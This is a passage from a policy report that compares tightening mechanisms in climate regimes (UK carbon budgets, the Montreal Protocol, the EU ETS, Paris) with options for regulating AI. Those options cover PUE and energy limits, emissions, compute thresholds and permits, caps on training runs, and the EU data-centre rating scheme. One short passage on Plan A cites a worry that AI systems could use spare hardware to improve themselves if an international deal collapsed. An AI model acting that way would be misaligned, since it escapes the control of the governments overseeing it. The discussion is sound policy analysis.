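| December 2020 | The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts, recommends 965 million tonnes |
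| June 2021 | Parliament approves that figure |
| By 30 June each year | The committee reports on progress towards the budgets |
| By 15 October each year | The government responds to the report |
| 2033–2037 | The budget applies |
| By 31 May 2039 | The government states whether it met the budget |

The government can set a budget that differs from the committee's advice, but it must publish its reasons. It can change a budget it has set only if circumstances have since changed significantly, and only after asking the committee again. It may carry a surplus into the next period, or borrow up to 1% of the next budget.

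If Britain exceeds a carbon budget, the government has to explain how it will make up for the excess in later periods, but ministers don't pay a fine. The Climate Change Act also requires the government to have policies that will meet the budgets, and campaigners can take it to court long before a budget period ends. The High Court ruled in 2022 that the government's net zero strategy didn't satisfy the act, and in 2024 it ruled against the replacement. Both times the government had to write a new plan.

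Britain has met all three budgets that have ended:

| Period | Budget, million tonnes | Counted emissions, million tonnes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 3,018 | 2,982 | 1% |
| 2013–2017 | 2,782 | 2,398 | 14% |
| 2018–2022 | 2,544 | 2,153 | 15% |

For the years Britain belonged to the EU ETS, these figures include its share of the ETS cap instead of what its power stations and factories actually emitted. The committee also attributed part of the third surplus to the financial crisis and the pandemic, and in 2024 it advised the government not to carry the surplus forward.

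Setting budgets twelve years ahead gives investors time to plan, but it also keeps budgets based on an older target in force. When Parliament raised the 2050 target in 2019, from an 80% cut to net zero, the budgets up to 2032 stayed as they were. The limit therefore falls 44%, from 1,725 million tonnes in the fifth budget to 965 million in the sixth, even though the sixth also includes international flights and shipping.

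Parliament could repeal the whole act with an ordinary majority. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to repeal it if her party won power.

### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

The Montreal Protocol started out fairly weak. In 1987 its members agreed to halve their use of five CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. They also gave themselves an unusually quick way to go further:

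1. At least every four years, the members reassess the limits. Panels of experts on atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and costs report to them first.
2. A member proposes an adjustment, and the secretariat circulates it at least six months before the yearly meeting.
3. The members try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others.
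4. Six months after the UN formally notifies the members, the adjustment binds all of them, including any that voted against it.

No parliament has to ratify the change. The members have always reached consensus, though the possibility of a vote probably makes it harder for one country to hold out. They can skip ratification only for chemicals that the treaty already covers. Adding new ones takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members adopted one in 2016 to add HFCs, which had replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals but are powerful greenhouse gases.

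Members of the Montreal Protocol tightened its CFC limits soon after the treaty took effect. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrialised countries forward to 1996. In 2007 they brought forward the developing countries' phase-out of HCFCs, a milder substitute, from 2040 to 2030. Each time, the treaty's technology panel could show that substitutes existed or soon would.

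A country that misses a deadline first gets help. Richer members pay into a fund that covers the extra costs of developing countries. If help doesn't work, the other members can issue a warning or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the controlled chemicals. The treaty also restricts trade in these chemicals with non-members, which gave reluctant governments a good reason to join. Members can apply for exemptions where no substitute exists, and American farmers relied on these for years to keep using the pesticide methyl bromide.

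The members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. In their 2022 assessment, the treaty's scientists expected the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level by 2040 over most of the world and by around 2066 over the Antarctic.

There has been at least one serious case of cheating. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) used air samples to show that emissions of the gas had been rising since 2012. Countries' own reports would never have revealed this, because they showed almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell within about two years of the finding becoming public.

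### Who decides, and what failure costs

| | Who decides | What triggers a change | Can the target weaken? | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | Each country for itself | A deadline every five years, after a stocktake | It shouldn't, but no rule clearly prevents it | Letters, perhaps public naming |
| EU ETS | EU legislators | The cap falls automatically; a new law changes the rate | Yes, by a new law | Companies short of allowances pay a fine and still owe them |
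| UK Climate Change Act | Government and Parliament, on the committee's advice | A deadline every five years | If circumstances change significantly, or by repeal | Explanations, make-up plans and court cases |
| Montreal Protocol | The members together | An expert assessment at least every four years, then a member's proposal | Mostly through exemptions | Aid, then warnings, then loss of trading rights |

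The four designs differ most when politicians can't agree. If EU legislators deadlock over a new factor, the cap keeps falling at the old rate. A British budget stays in law while governments argue about the next one, and the Montreal timetable continues unless members change it. Under Paris, a government that does nothing has no new pledge. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the November 2026 summit ended without its planned "pact". The dates for reports and pledges still stand, because the cycle doesn't require a new agreement every year, but the content of the pledges depends on new decisions by nearly 200 governments.

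Some agreements are also easier to leave than others. The United States left the Paris Agreement by giving a year's notice, and its pledges lapsed. Requiring each member to tighten its own pledge can't stop the combined pledges from weakening when a large member leaves. No country has left the Montreal Protocol, and one that did would face the protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members.

### Did the ratchets cause the cuts?

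Emissions can fall for other reasons while a treaty is in force, but the case that the treaty caused the fall is strongest for the Montreal Protocol. Countries stopped making CFCs around the dates the treaty set, and few people would have replaced a cheap, useful chemical on that timetable unless required to. The problem was also easier than climate change, because a small number of companies made the chemicals and some of them stood to profit from the substitutes.

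Researchers can test the ETS more directly because it leaves out small plants. Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans (2023), in *The joint impact of the European Union emissions trading system on carbon emissions and economic performance*, compared plants in the scheme with similar plants outside it in four countries. They found that the scheme reduced emissions by about 10% between 2005 and 2012, with no sign that it hurt companies' profits or jobs. This supports having a cap but provides little evidence about tightening one, because the reduction factor didn't apply until 2013. The allowance price rose from under €10 in 2017 to more than €80 in 2022 as legislators tightened the scheme, but expensive natural gas also pushed it up by making coal more attractive to power companies.

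In Britain, the largest emissions cuts came from closing coal power stations. A separate tax on carbon from power generation, introduced in 2013, was a major cause of those closures. The carbon budgets may have helped governments keep the tax, but this can't be confirmed because nobody knows what would have happened without them.

The effect of the Paris Agreement is the hardest to assess because almost every country joined, leaving no comparison group. Its defenders cite forecasts instead. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, Stiell (2026), the UN's climate chief, writes that the world would be heading for well over 4°C of warming without UN-led cooperation, compared with around 2.6°C if countries keep their current pledges. In a message to governments in November 2025, he compared a projected 12% cut in emissions by 2035 with the 20–48% rise expected before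 the agreement.

That rise comes from three scenarios in which governments adopt little or no climate policy. Hausfather and Peters (2020) had already argued in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* that the most extreme scenario of this kind was unlikely because it required a huge expansion of coal. According to UNEP, solar and wind power have also grown faster since 2015 than even optimistic forecasts predicted. Cheap solar panels cut emissions whatever a country has pledged. But government support helped make the panels cheap, and some of that support followed from climate pledges, so it would also be unfair to give the treaty no credit for solar power.

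Changes in method also make progress harder to measure. Between its 2024 and 2025 reports, UNEP lowered its projection of warming under current policies from 3.1°C to 2.8°C. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) attributes part of the progress in that year's projections to updated methods. Emissions growth is a cruder test, but it doesn't depend on a forecast. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by an average of 0.8% a year since 2016. The slowdown is consistent with the defenders' argument, but the later period includes the pandemic, which temporarily reduced emissions.

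Scholars disagree about whether repeated pledges should be expected to work. *Catalytic Cooperation* (Hale, 2020) argues that a weak start can be enough, because early action lowers costs and builds support for those who follow. On this view, pledges should be judged by whether countries do more over time, and the Glasgow round was encouraging. The 2035 round is a problem for the theory because the total got weaker even though solar power and batteries were cheaper than ever when governments wrote their pledges. An earlier draft of the summit text by the COP31 Presidency cites a finding that countries used the results of the first stocktake in their new pledges. That shows they read the results, but they might have pledged the same without them.

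*An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested the idea in a laboratory. Players set a group target, pledged money towards avoiding a shared loss and then decided how much to pay. In some groups, they also reviewed one another's behaviour. The reviews led to higher targets and pledges but made little difference to what people paid. The players were students with small sums at stake, so governments, which answer to voters and courts, may behave differently.

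The pressure may come from those voters. In *Naming and shaming as a strategy for enforcing the Paris Agreement*, Dannenberg, Lumkowsky and colleagues (2023) surveyed climate policy experts from around the world. The experts expected public criticism to work best in countries with strong political institutions, a worried public and ambitious pledges, which are the countries that need it least.

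## Choosing which quantity to tighten

The regimes in the previous section all limit a substance that causes the damage directly. An AI regulator can choose from four quantities, and only emissions fit that description.

| Quantity | Harm it tracks | Who controls it | How to meet a target without the intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency | Wasted electricity | The building's operator for cooling; the developer for software and models | Improve the ratio while using more energy |
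| Total energy | Strain on the grid | The operator and its customers | Move the work abroad, or burn gas on site if only grid power counts |
| Emissions | Climate change | The operator and its power suppliers | Buy certificates |
| Compute | Dangerous capabilities, indirectly | The developer | Train more efficiently, split the run or use more inference |

### Efficiency and rebound

Suppose the hypothetical cluster runs all year in a building with a PUE of 1.6. Its servers use 196 GWh and the whole building uses 314 GWh. Lowering the PUE to 1.2 cuts the total by 25%, to 235 GWh, for the same IT load. If the operator then doubles the number of servers, the total rises to 470 GWh, 50% more than at the start, and the site still meets a PUE target of 1.2.

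PUE also cannot fall below 1.0. Reducing it from 1.6 to 1.0 would save only 37.5% of total energy for the same IT load, and a 60% increase in IT load would cancel that saving. At the rate the IEA estimates for AI-focused data centres in 2025, growth of that size takes about 14 months.

A target for the computing itself would capture savings from better chips and software, which PUE misses. *Position* (2026), a paper on measuring AI's efficiency, calls for researchers and benchmarks to report joules per token, along with utilisation and PUE-adjusted power. But a developer could meet a limit on energy per token with a model that writes longer answers.

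Efficiency can also increase demand, because people use more of a service when it gets cheaper. The extra use offsets part of the expected energy saving. Economists call this the rebound effect and measure it as the share of the expected saving that is lost. If rebound exceeds 100%, total energy use rises. This is the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased coal consumption. The doubling in the example above is rebound only if the lower PUE caused it.

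Rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose a developer halves both the energy and the price of a token. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers use 41% more tokens, so energy use falls by 29% instead of 50%. With an elasticity of 1, energy use stays the same, and with 1.2, it rises by 15%.

Better cooling probably causes little rebound, because electricity is a small part of the price of compute. At an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the invented run's 14.0 GWh would cost $1.4 million, about 8% of the cost of renting the chips. Moving from a PUE of 1.6 to 1.2 would lower total costs by less than 3%. Software that gets twice as many tokens from the same chip roughly halves the chip and electricity costs of each token, so it is much more likely to increase demand.

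The evidence on rebound in AI is mixed. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where several companies often sell access to the same model. Using daily price differences between sellers, they found a price elasticity of demand just above one. Some of that response comes from customers switching sellers rather than using more AI, and the researchers conclude that a short-run Jevons paradox is unlikely across the market. They say they couldn't fully separate the effect of prices on demand from the effect of demand on prices.

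*State of AI* (2026), which analysed 100 trillion tokens from the same marketplace, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more usage. But it compared different models, and expensive models tend to be better, so the figure is weak evidence of how usage changes when one model gets cheaper. The study also reports "some evidence" of the Jevons paradox among cheap, capable models, though it didn't test for cause and effect.

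Over longer periods, demand has grown faster than efficiency. *Expert Assessment* (2025) reports Meta's finding that its efficiency gains encouraged new uses of AI and that its electricity demand for AI kept rising. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, note that Google cut emissions per prompt more than 30-fold while AI emissions as a whole kept growing. Fortune (2026) reports that token prices have fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026.

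None of this shows how much of the growth was due to efficiency. Models also improved, and demand would have grown even at the old prices. Demirer and colleagues found that models matching the best of 2023 had become about 1,000 times cheaper, yet the average price customers paid per token had barely changed. Customers had moved to better models instead of paying less for the same quality.

For comparison, *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites one simulation that estimated economy-wide rebound at 30% in the short run and 50% in the long run, and another that estimated it at 87% for Spain. An efficiency rule for AI could therefore save energy compared with no rule, but a regulator shouldn't promise that total energy use will fall.

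### Total energy and emissions

A limit or tax on total energy closes the loophole in efficiency targets, but it treats clean and dirty electricity alike. Bornstein and Bedi raise this objection to a proposed tax of $0.052 per kilowatt-hour on data centres. For the invented run, the tax would be $728,000 in both Sweden and Poland, which is $2,600 per tonne of CO₂ on the Swedish grid and $74 on the Polish one. Bornstein and Bedi also expect companies to move to countries without the tax.

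The same feature makes sense for a grid operator, because a megawatt takes up the same capacity on a power line whether it comes from wind or coal. But a limit on demand at peak hours is more useful for this purpose than an annual total, which a site could meet by shutting down servers on mild spring nights while still drawing full power on the hottest afternoon in August.

Emissions are the best quantity to tighten for climate policy, provided the rules don't let an operator meet its target with cheap certificates. In the EU, power stations already need an allowance for each tonne they emit, so a separate cap on data centres' emissions could free allowances for other emitters.

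A data centre's emissions report also leaves out what customers do with its models. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) argues that digital technologies can make oil and gas cheaper to extract and so increase demand for them. A site that runs entirely on wind power could contribute to that demand while reporting zero emissions. No operator could estimate this effect for each customer, so a carbon price on the fuel is a better remedy than more reporting.

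### Why a FLOP is not like a tonne of CO₂

A tonne of CO₂ does the same damage whether a steelworks or a data centre emits it, and it means the same in the 2010 accounts as in the 2030 accounts. The harm from a FLOP depends on its use. Most FLOP do no harm, such as those used for weather forecasts or film recommendations, but some may contribute to a model that can attack power grids.

Emissions also add up in a way that dangerous capabilities don't. A hundred factories that each emit a million tonnes warm the climate as much as one that emits 100 million, so a regulator can let companies trade carbon permits without worrying about who ends up with them. But a single training run of 10²⁶ FLOP may produce a model far more capable than any of the modest models from a hundred runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, and trading compute permits could put most of the compute into the largest run.

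A country that stops training dangerous models gains little if another country trains them soon afterwards, whereas a country that cuts its emissions reduces the world's total as long as the polluting factories don't move abroad. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

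### A threshold that changes meaning

The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling as developers find better algorithms and data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that it falls by a factor of two to six each year, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates ranging from three to 60. Even if it only halves each year, a developer could reproduce the invented model with less compute than the EU's threshold after about three months.

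Training compute for the leading language models, meanwhile, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026). A regulator who wants to keep a threshold's meaning constant therefore has to choose which meaning to preserve, because the two trends call for moving the threshold in opposite directions. The table starts from 10²⁵ FLOP.

| What the threshold should keep covering | Yearly change | Threshold after three years |
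|---|---|---|
| Only the largest training runs | × 5 | 1.25 × 10²⁷ |
| The same capability, if needed compute falls 3-fold a year | ÷ 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| The same capability, if needed compute falls 60-fold a year | ÷ 60 | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

The invented cluster could finish a run at the second of these thresholds in 16 hours. A single chip at 40% utilisation could finish a run at the third in 32 hours. A 60-fold fall seems unlikely to continue for three years, but the range is too wide for a regulator to rely much on one standard rate.

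Research on the causes of this progress makes a single rate even harder to defend. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes helped more at larger scale, so small training runs may have improved much less than the headline rate implies. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated how much capability rose each year for the same training compute, and its highest estimate is 16 times its lowest.

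Prices show the same trend, but they measure money rather than computation, so a regulator can't divide a FLOP threshold by the rate at which they fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. It also cites an estimate of 10- to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance, and yearly falls of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold in the cost of a correct answer on two mathematics tests. These are costs of running models, not training them, and they also reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers.

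Inference adds a second problem because it can improve a finished model's results without adding to its training compute. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) therefore proposes two limits, for example 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for inference. The invented cluster could run at full speed under the inference limit, since its peak is about a sixth of that.

The amount of AI work possible under a fixed FLOP/s limit also changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The difference arises because inference also depends on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips. If agent capacity per FLOP/s grew at the same rate for chips under a fixed limit, they could do about 77% more agent work after a year.

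### Permits for compute

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph's February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, argues for trading compute like carbon. Cloud providers already log and bill for chip use, so a regulator could regulate a physical quantity instead of judging what models can do. The regulator would first decide which training runs are high-stakes, then cap their total compute for a set period and require permits for it. Developers could trade permits, and those with stronger safeguards would need fewer per FLOP. Random audits and rising penalties would discourage cheating.

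Suppose independent evaluators gave the invented developer a multiplier of 0.8 for good safeguards. Its run would need permits for 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it had poor safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5. The best feature of the proposal is that it would give safety work a clear financial value. But the multiplier brings back the subjective judgement that counting compute was supposed to avoid, and companies would have a strong reason to lobby over it.

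Christoph admits that "compute is not harm", that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold, and that governments might misuse the monitoring. He answers that banking regulators face similar problems when they set capital requirements by risk, and that an imperfect price is better than none. This argument is convincing for carbon, because even a badly set price discourages every tonne emitted. But a badly set price on compute could discourage harmless medical research while letting a developer with more efficient algorithms train a dangerous model cheaply.

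Bornstein and Bedi propose permits for inference instead. They want to reduce emissions and help smaller companies, and they consider a cap on all AI development too harsh. Each company would receive free allowances by this formula:

allowances = computation × benchmark × adjustment

Computation is the number of FLOP the company performs, perhaps averaged over two years, and the benchmark is an efficient level of energy use per FLOP. The adjustment could reward clean power. Giving out allowances for free is meant to stop companies from moving abroad ("AI leakage"). A company whose chips use 10% less energy per FLOP than the benchmark could perform 11% more computation or sell its spare allowances.

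The formula is closer to an efficiency standard with trading, because it doesn't cap the total. If every company doubles its computation, total allowances eventually double too. The formula also penalises one of the best ways to save energy, because a company that halves the FLOP needed for each answer later receives half as many allowances.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would use less computation under their permit system. In their model, a company weighs better performance against a running cost *a* per FLOP when choosing how much computation to buy. Permits add a price *b* per FLOP, because a company can't sell the permits it uses. Its best choice falls from (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), where *k* describes how quickly extra computation improves performance. If *k* is 1 and the permit price equals the running cost, use falls by 29%. The proof is correct, but a tax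 of *b* per FLOP would have the same effect. The proof also leaves out next year's allocation. A company that uses less now receives fewer permits later, which weakens its incentive to cut use.

Plan A, a 2026 scenario by Larsen and colleagues for international control of AI, would limit how much computing capacity countries can build. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), governments would auction tradable permits to build compute and robots and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". The paper treats this as a tax on capital combined with a universal basic income. It considers the charge harder to evade than a tax on existing machines because companies buy the permits before they build anything. Counting new chips is also far easier than checking what computations existing chips have run.

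### Limits on single training runs

Most treaty proposals limit the compute used in each training run, which addresses the danger better than a cap on total compute. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for those above 10²². They aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. The invented run is 12 times the proposed limit, and DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would also exceed it.

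Such proposals focus on training because it is easier to control than inference. Barnett points out that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, a government would have to monitor very small clusters, and it could never prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

Falling compute needs also threaten these limits. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that these needs fall threefold a year, and conclude that a treaty must also restrict research into better algorithms. They call this "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, since progress would otherwise make ordinary computers dangerous. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first as the necessary clusters shrink. According to Epoch AI, the best openly available models that run on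 a consumer graphics card already lag the frontier by a year or less.

Critics also worry that governments would use chip tracking and restrictions on research to control their citizens. Scher and colleagues respond that a race to superintelligence could leave one company or a few people with unrivalled power, and that narrow legal authority and shared international control would reduce the risk of abuse. Their answer depends on superintelligence being both likely and close, and someone who doubts either will see little benefit to justify the surveillance. Their plan exempts groups of chips equivalent to 16 or fewer H100s, so it wouldn't cover a home computer. But *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which defends Plan A, acknowledges that consumer chips might need their own permits or a redesign if production doubled.

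Supporters of restraint disagree about whether to limit hardware or software first. Plan A would pause software progress around 2030 but let computing capacity grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that if the deal collapsed, AI systems could use that hardware to improve themselves. The article uses Plan A's own estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes this process five times faster, which implies that it would run 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040.

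Forethought leans towards freezing hardware first, because governments can add chips later but would struggle to destroy them. It concedes that bigger models with readable reasoning may be safer than smaller, more opaque ones, and that new software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. The argument relies on speculative estimates, but the point about reversibility holds even if they are far too high.

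### A quantity for each purpose

Efficiency targets work well for wasteful buildings because the operator controls the cooling, better cooling causes little rebound, and a meter can confirm the result. Once a site's PUE is close to 1.1, a stricter target gains very little.

To protect the grid, regulators should limit a site's demand at peak hours. The limit should depend on local capacity, since a megawatt is harder to supply in Dublin than in a region with spare power. To protect the climate, they should target emissions, preferably through a carbon price at the power station or gas turbine. Where no such price exists, a target for data centres should use location-based figures, or at least require hourly matching.

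Compute works best as a reporting threshold that safety regulators use to decide which models to test. Misjudging a model's risk from its compute then leads to an unnecessary or missed test rather than a ban. A hard limit on the compute used in a single training run makes sense only if governments conclude that models above it are too dangerous to train and the other leading countries join. A tradable cap on total FLOP is a poor tool for either climate or safety policy. If governments want to slow AI development as a whole, a cap on new chip production would be easier to check than a cap on FLOP.

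## Writing the review clause and the tightening schedule

Once a regulator has chosen a quantity, the law must specify when the requirement gets stricter and who can change it. A review clause normally names an authority and a date. Many clauses omit what happens if the authority does nothing, though this matters at least as much.

### The EU's label

The EU is moving from reports to ratings, and perhaps to standards. On 21 September 2026 the European Commission published its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), numbered C(2026) 3472, which turns the figures in the EU reporting database into a label for each site. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council have two months to scrutinise the regulation. They can reject it but can't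 amend it, and either can ask for two more months.

The label resembles the one on a fridge, with one scale from A to G for PUE and another for water use, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July draft. Class A requires a PUE of 1.15 or less, and class G is anything above 1.90. For water, class A allows up to 0.10 litres per kWh of IT energy, and class G starts above 1.00. In the March draft, published in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), class B ends at a PUE of 1.25 and class C at 1.35. The invented cluster's building, at 1.2, would get a B. To reach an A, it would have to cut its annual energy use by 9.8 GWh, or about 4%.

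The July draft sets 15 August 2027 as the date for the first labels. The database would generate them automatically each year, and anyone could look them up, which would partly lift the secrecy around individual sites. The European Commission's March draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), explains that the Commission had to amend the confidentiality clause to publish the labels.

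According to the same document, the Commission set the class limits using the first round of filings, along with existing standards and laws. Those filings were patchy, so some of the limits may be in the wrong place. This is tolerable for a label, where the worst outcome is a wrong letter, but a binding limit based on the same data could force an operator to rebuild its cooling system.

Changes in measurement can also move a site between classes. Under the July draft, operators measure IT energy at the rack instead of at the power distribution unit. This should raise PUE values, because energy lost between the two points no longer counts as IT energy, although Linklaters expects the values to improve. Suppose a building uses 125 GWh, of which 100 GWh passes through the distribution units and 97 GWh reaches the racks. Its PUE rises from 1.25 to 1.29 and its class falls from B to C. Another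 change helps operators by letting them deduct the energy they use to raise waste heat to a useful temperature. Anyone who compares the 2027 labels with the 2024 filings will need to correct for both changes.

Critics object to what the label leaves out. Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticizes the March draft for ignoring the efficiency of IT equipment, which matters far more at an AI site than the last few hundredths of PUE. *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026), from the trade association CCIA, objects that the scheme neglects differences between sites and regions. This objection has merit because cooling takes less energy in Finland than in Spain, and operators in hot places can often lower their PUE only by evaporating more water.

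Mereu (2026), in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*, reports the objection that a site running on fossil fuels can earn a good label with annual certificates. The July draft partly addresses this by showing two separate indicators on the label, a basic one with no time-matching and a stricter one that requires both time-matching and new generating capacity. Buyers who know the difference can use the stricter figure, but most probably won't know it.

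### What the label's review can change

The March draft set the first review for 31 March 2029, according to the law firm Philip Lee (2026). The July text brought it forward to 31 December 2028, with further reviews every three years. The Brussels Times also reports a date of end-2028 for the published version. By then the Commission should have two years of labels to look at.

Under the July draft, the review may consider a single combined score, indicators for IT equipment, and "partial certification or auditing of reported data". So for at least two years, the labels would be based on figures that no outside verifier has to check. That is a weakness if, as Linklaters expects, banks and public buyers start using the labels to decide whom to finance or hire, because an operator at 1.26 would then have a good reason to find a way to report 1.25.

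The clause obliges the Commission to review the scheme and report, but not to change anything. Fridge labels show what can go wrong. As appliances improved, most of them reached the top classes, and the EU responded by adding A+, A++ and A+++, which gave shoppers very little information. A 2017 EU regulation restored the A to G scale and introduced a numerical trigger. The Commission must now review an appliance label when it estimates that 30% of the units sold are in class A, or 50% in classes A and B, provided it expects the technology to improve further.

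A data centre label could use the same trigger, but the regulator would have to decide whether to count all sites equally or weight them by electricity use. In the first EU round, sites above 10 MW had an average PUE of 1.21, which is a B. With weighting, the 50% trigger might therefore be met on the day the first labels came out. If all sites counted equally, the many small sites with worse PUEs could delay a review for years.

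### Minimum standards

A label doesn't require anyone to improve, so the Commission is also preparing minimum performance standards. The European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) says that the public consultation ends on 14 December 2026 and that a legislative proposal is planned for the second quarter of 2027. Mereu lists the limits under discussion but mistakenly writes that they should become binding in that quarter. Parliament and the member states' governments must first agree on the proposal. If they take two years, as they nearly did with the last change to the ETS cap, operators will have little time to prepare for limits that are meant to apply by 2030.

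The table compares those limits with the ones in Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as passed in 2023.

| | EU limits under discussion | German act |
|---|---|---|
| PUE, existing sites | Below 1.5 by 2030 | 1.5 from July 2027; 1.3 from July 2030 |
| PUE, new sites | Below 1.3 by design; below 1.4 within three years of operation | 1.2 within two years of opening |
| Water per kWh of IT energy | 0.4 litres by 2030 | No limit |
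| Renewable electricity | 100% by 2030 | 50% from 2024; 100% from 2027 |
| Reused energy, new sites | Not listed | 10%, rising to 20% for sites opening from July 2028 |

The EU would allow a new site a higher PUE in operation than in its design, probably because a building runs less efficiently while it is half empty. Much of the cooling and power equipment draws electricity regardless of how many servers customers have installed.

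The limits would hardly affect large AI sites. The invented cluster's building would meet every PUE limit in the EU column without changes. Small sites, which averaged a PUE of 1.64 in the first round, would have to improve, but each would save little. A site with 3 GWh of IT energy would save 0.42 GWh by going from 1.64 to 1.5. About 23 such sites together would save as much as the invented cluster's building would by going from 1.2 to 1.15.

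They wouldn't stop total electricity use from growing either. The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026) gives EU capacity as 12 gigawatts in 2025 and a projected 28 gigawatts in 2030, an increase of 133% that no plausible improvement in cooling would offset.

The data behind the standards is a bigger worry. The Commission's consultants are working from the first two rounds of filings, according to the European Commission's *Minimum performance standards for EU data centres*. Their study started at the end of January 2026 and runs for about 24 months, so it should end seven to ten months after the Commission plans to publish its proposal. It is odd to schedule the proposal before the study ends, though interim results may be good enough.

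Later filings may not help much. Mereu cites an unnamed Commission official as saying that only half of the 770 data centres required to report did so in 2026. That can't be quite right, because 770 is the number that filed in the first round, out of a much larger estimated total. If the official meant that only about half as many sites filed as in 2024, the Commission has less data than it did then.

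The industry's Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, whose members run more than 85% of Europe's data centre capacity, has argued for more time. Its statement *Hasty Imposition of Minimum Performance Standards May Undermine Environmental Progress* (2025) accepts minimum standards in principle but warns against rushing them. The data were poor in 2025, but operators supply the data, so delaying a rule until filings improve gives them a reason to keep filing badly.

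The Energy Efficiency Directive gave the Commission until 15 May 2025 to assess the first reports and to attach legislative proposals "where appropriate". A proposal in the second quarter of 2027 would follow that deadline by about two years, and no default limit took effect in the meantime.

The Commission also wants to triple data centre capacity within five to seven years, a goal in tension with strict standards. Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) describes a leaked draft of a voluntary agreement to speed up that expansion. Such an agreement wouldn't prevent the EU from adopting binding limits later, but companies that signed it could argue that they had already done their part.

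### Germany's dated limits

Germany wrote its limits and their dates into the act, so they tighten without a new decision. An operator that opened a site in 2024 knew then that it had to reach a PUE of 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030, and could buy cooling equipment accordingly.

When a stricter limit applies only to sites opened after a fixed date, developers with nearly finished buildings have a strong reason to hurry. A site that opened on 30 June 2026 has until July 2030 to reach a PUE of 1.3, whereas one that opened a day later has to reach 1.2 within two years and reuse a tenth of its energy. For a site whose IT equipment uses 196 GWh a year, the difference between 1.3 and 1.2 is almost 20 GWh a year. A limit that fell by 0.01 for each month of later opening would have had the same general effect without rewarding anyone for rushing.

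The EU's weaker plans could also weaken the act, because a government that wants to reduce burdens on business can treat an EU minimum standard as the most it will require. In their 2025 coalition agreement, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats promised to simplify the act and cut it back to what EU law requires. Adopting the EU limits that Mereu reports would raise the 2030 limit for existing sites from 1.3 to 1.5. For a site the size of the invented cluster, the limit on total use would rise from 255 GWh to 294 GWh.

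### Revising a compute threshold

Everyone agrees which direction is stricter for PUE. Raising a compute threshold, however, reduces the number of companies that must report, so a routine update can remove existing duties.

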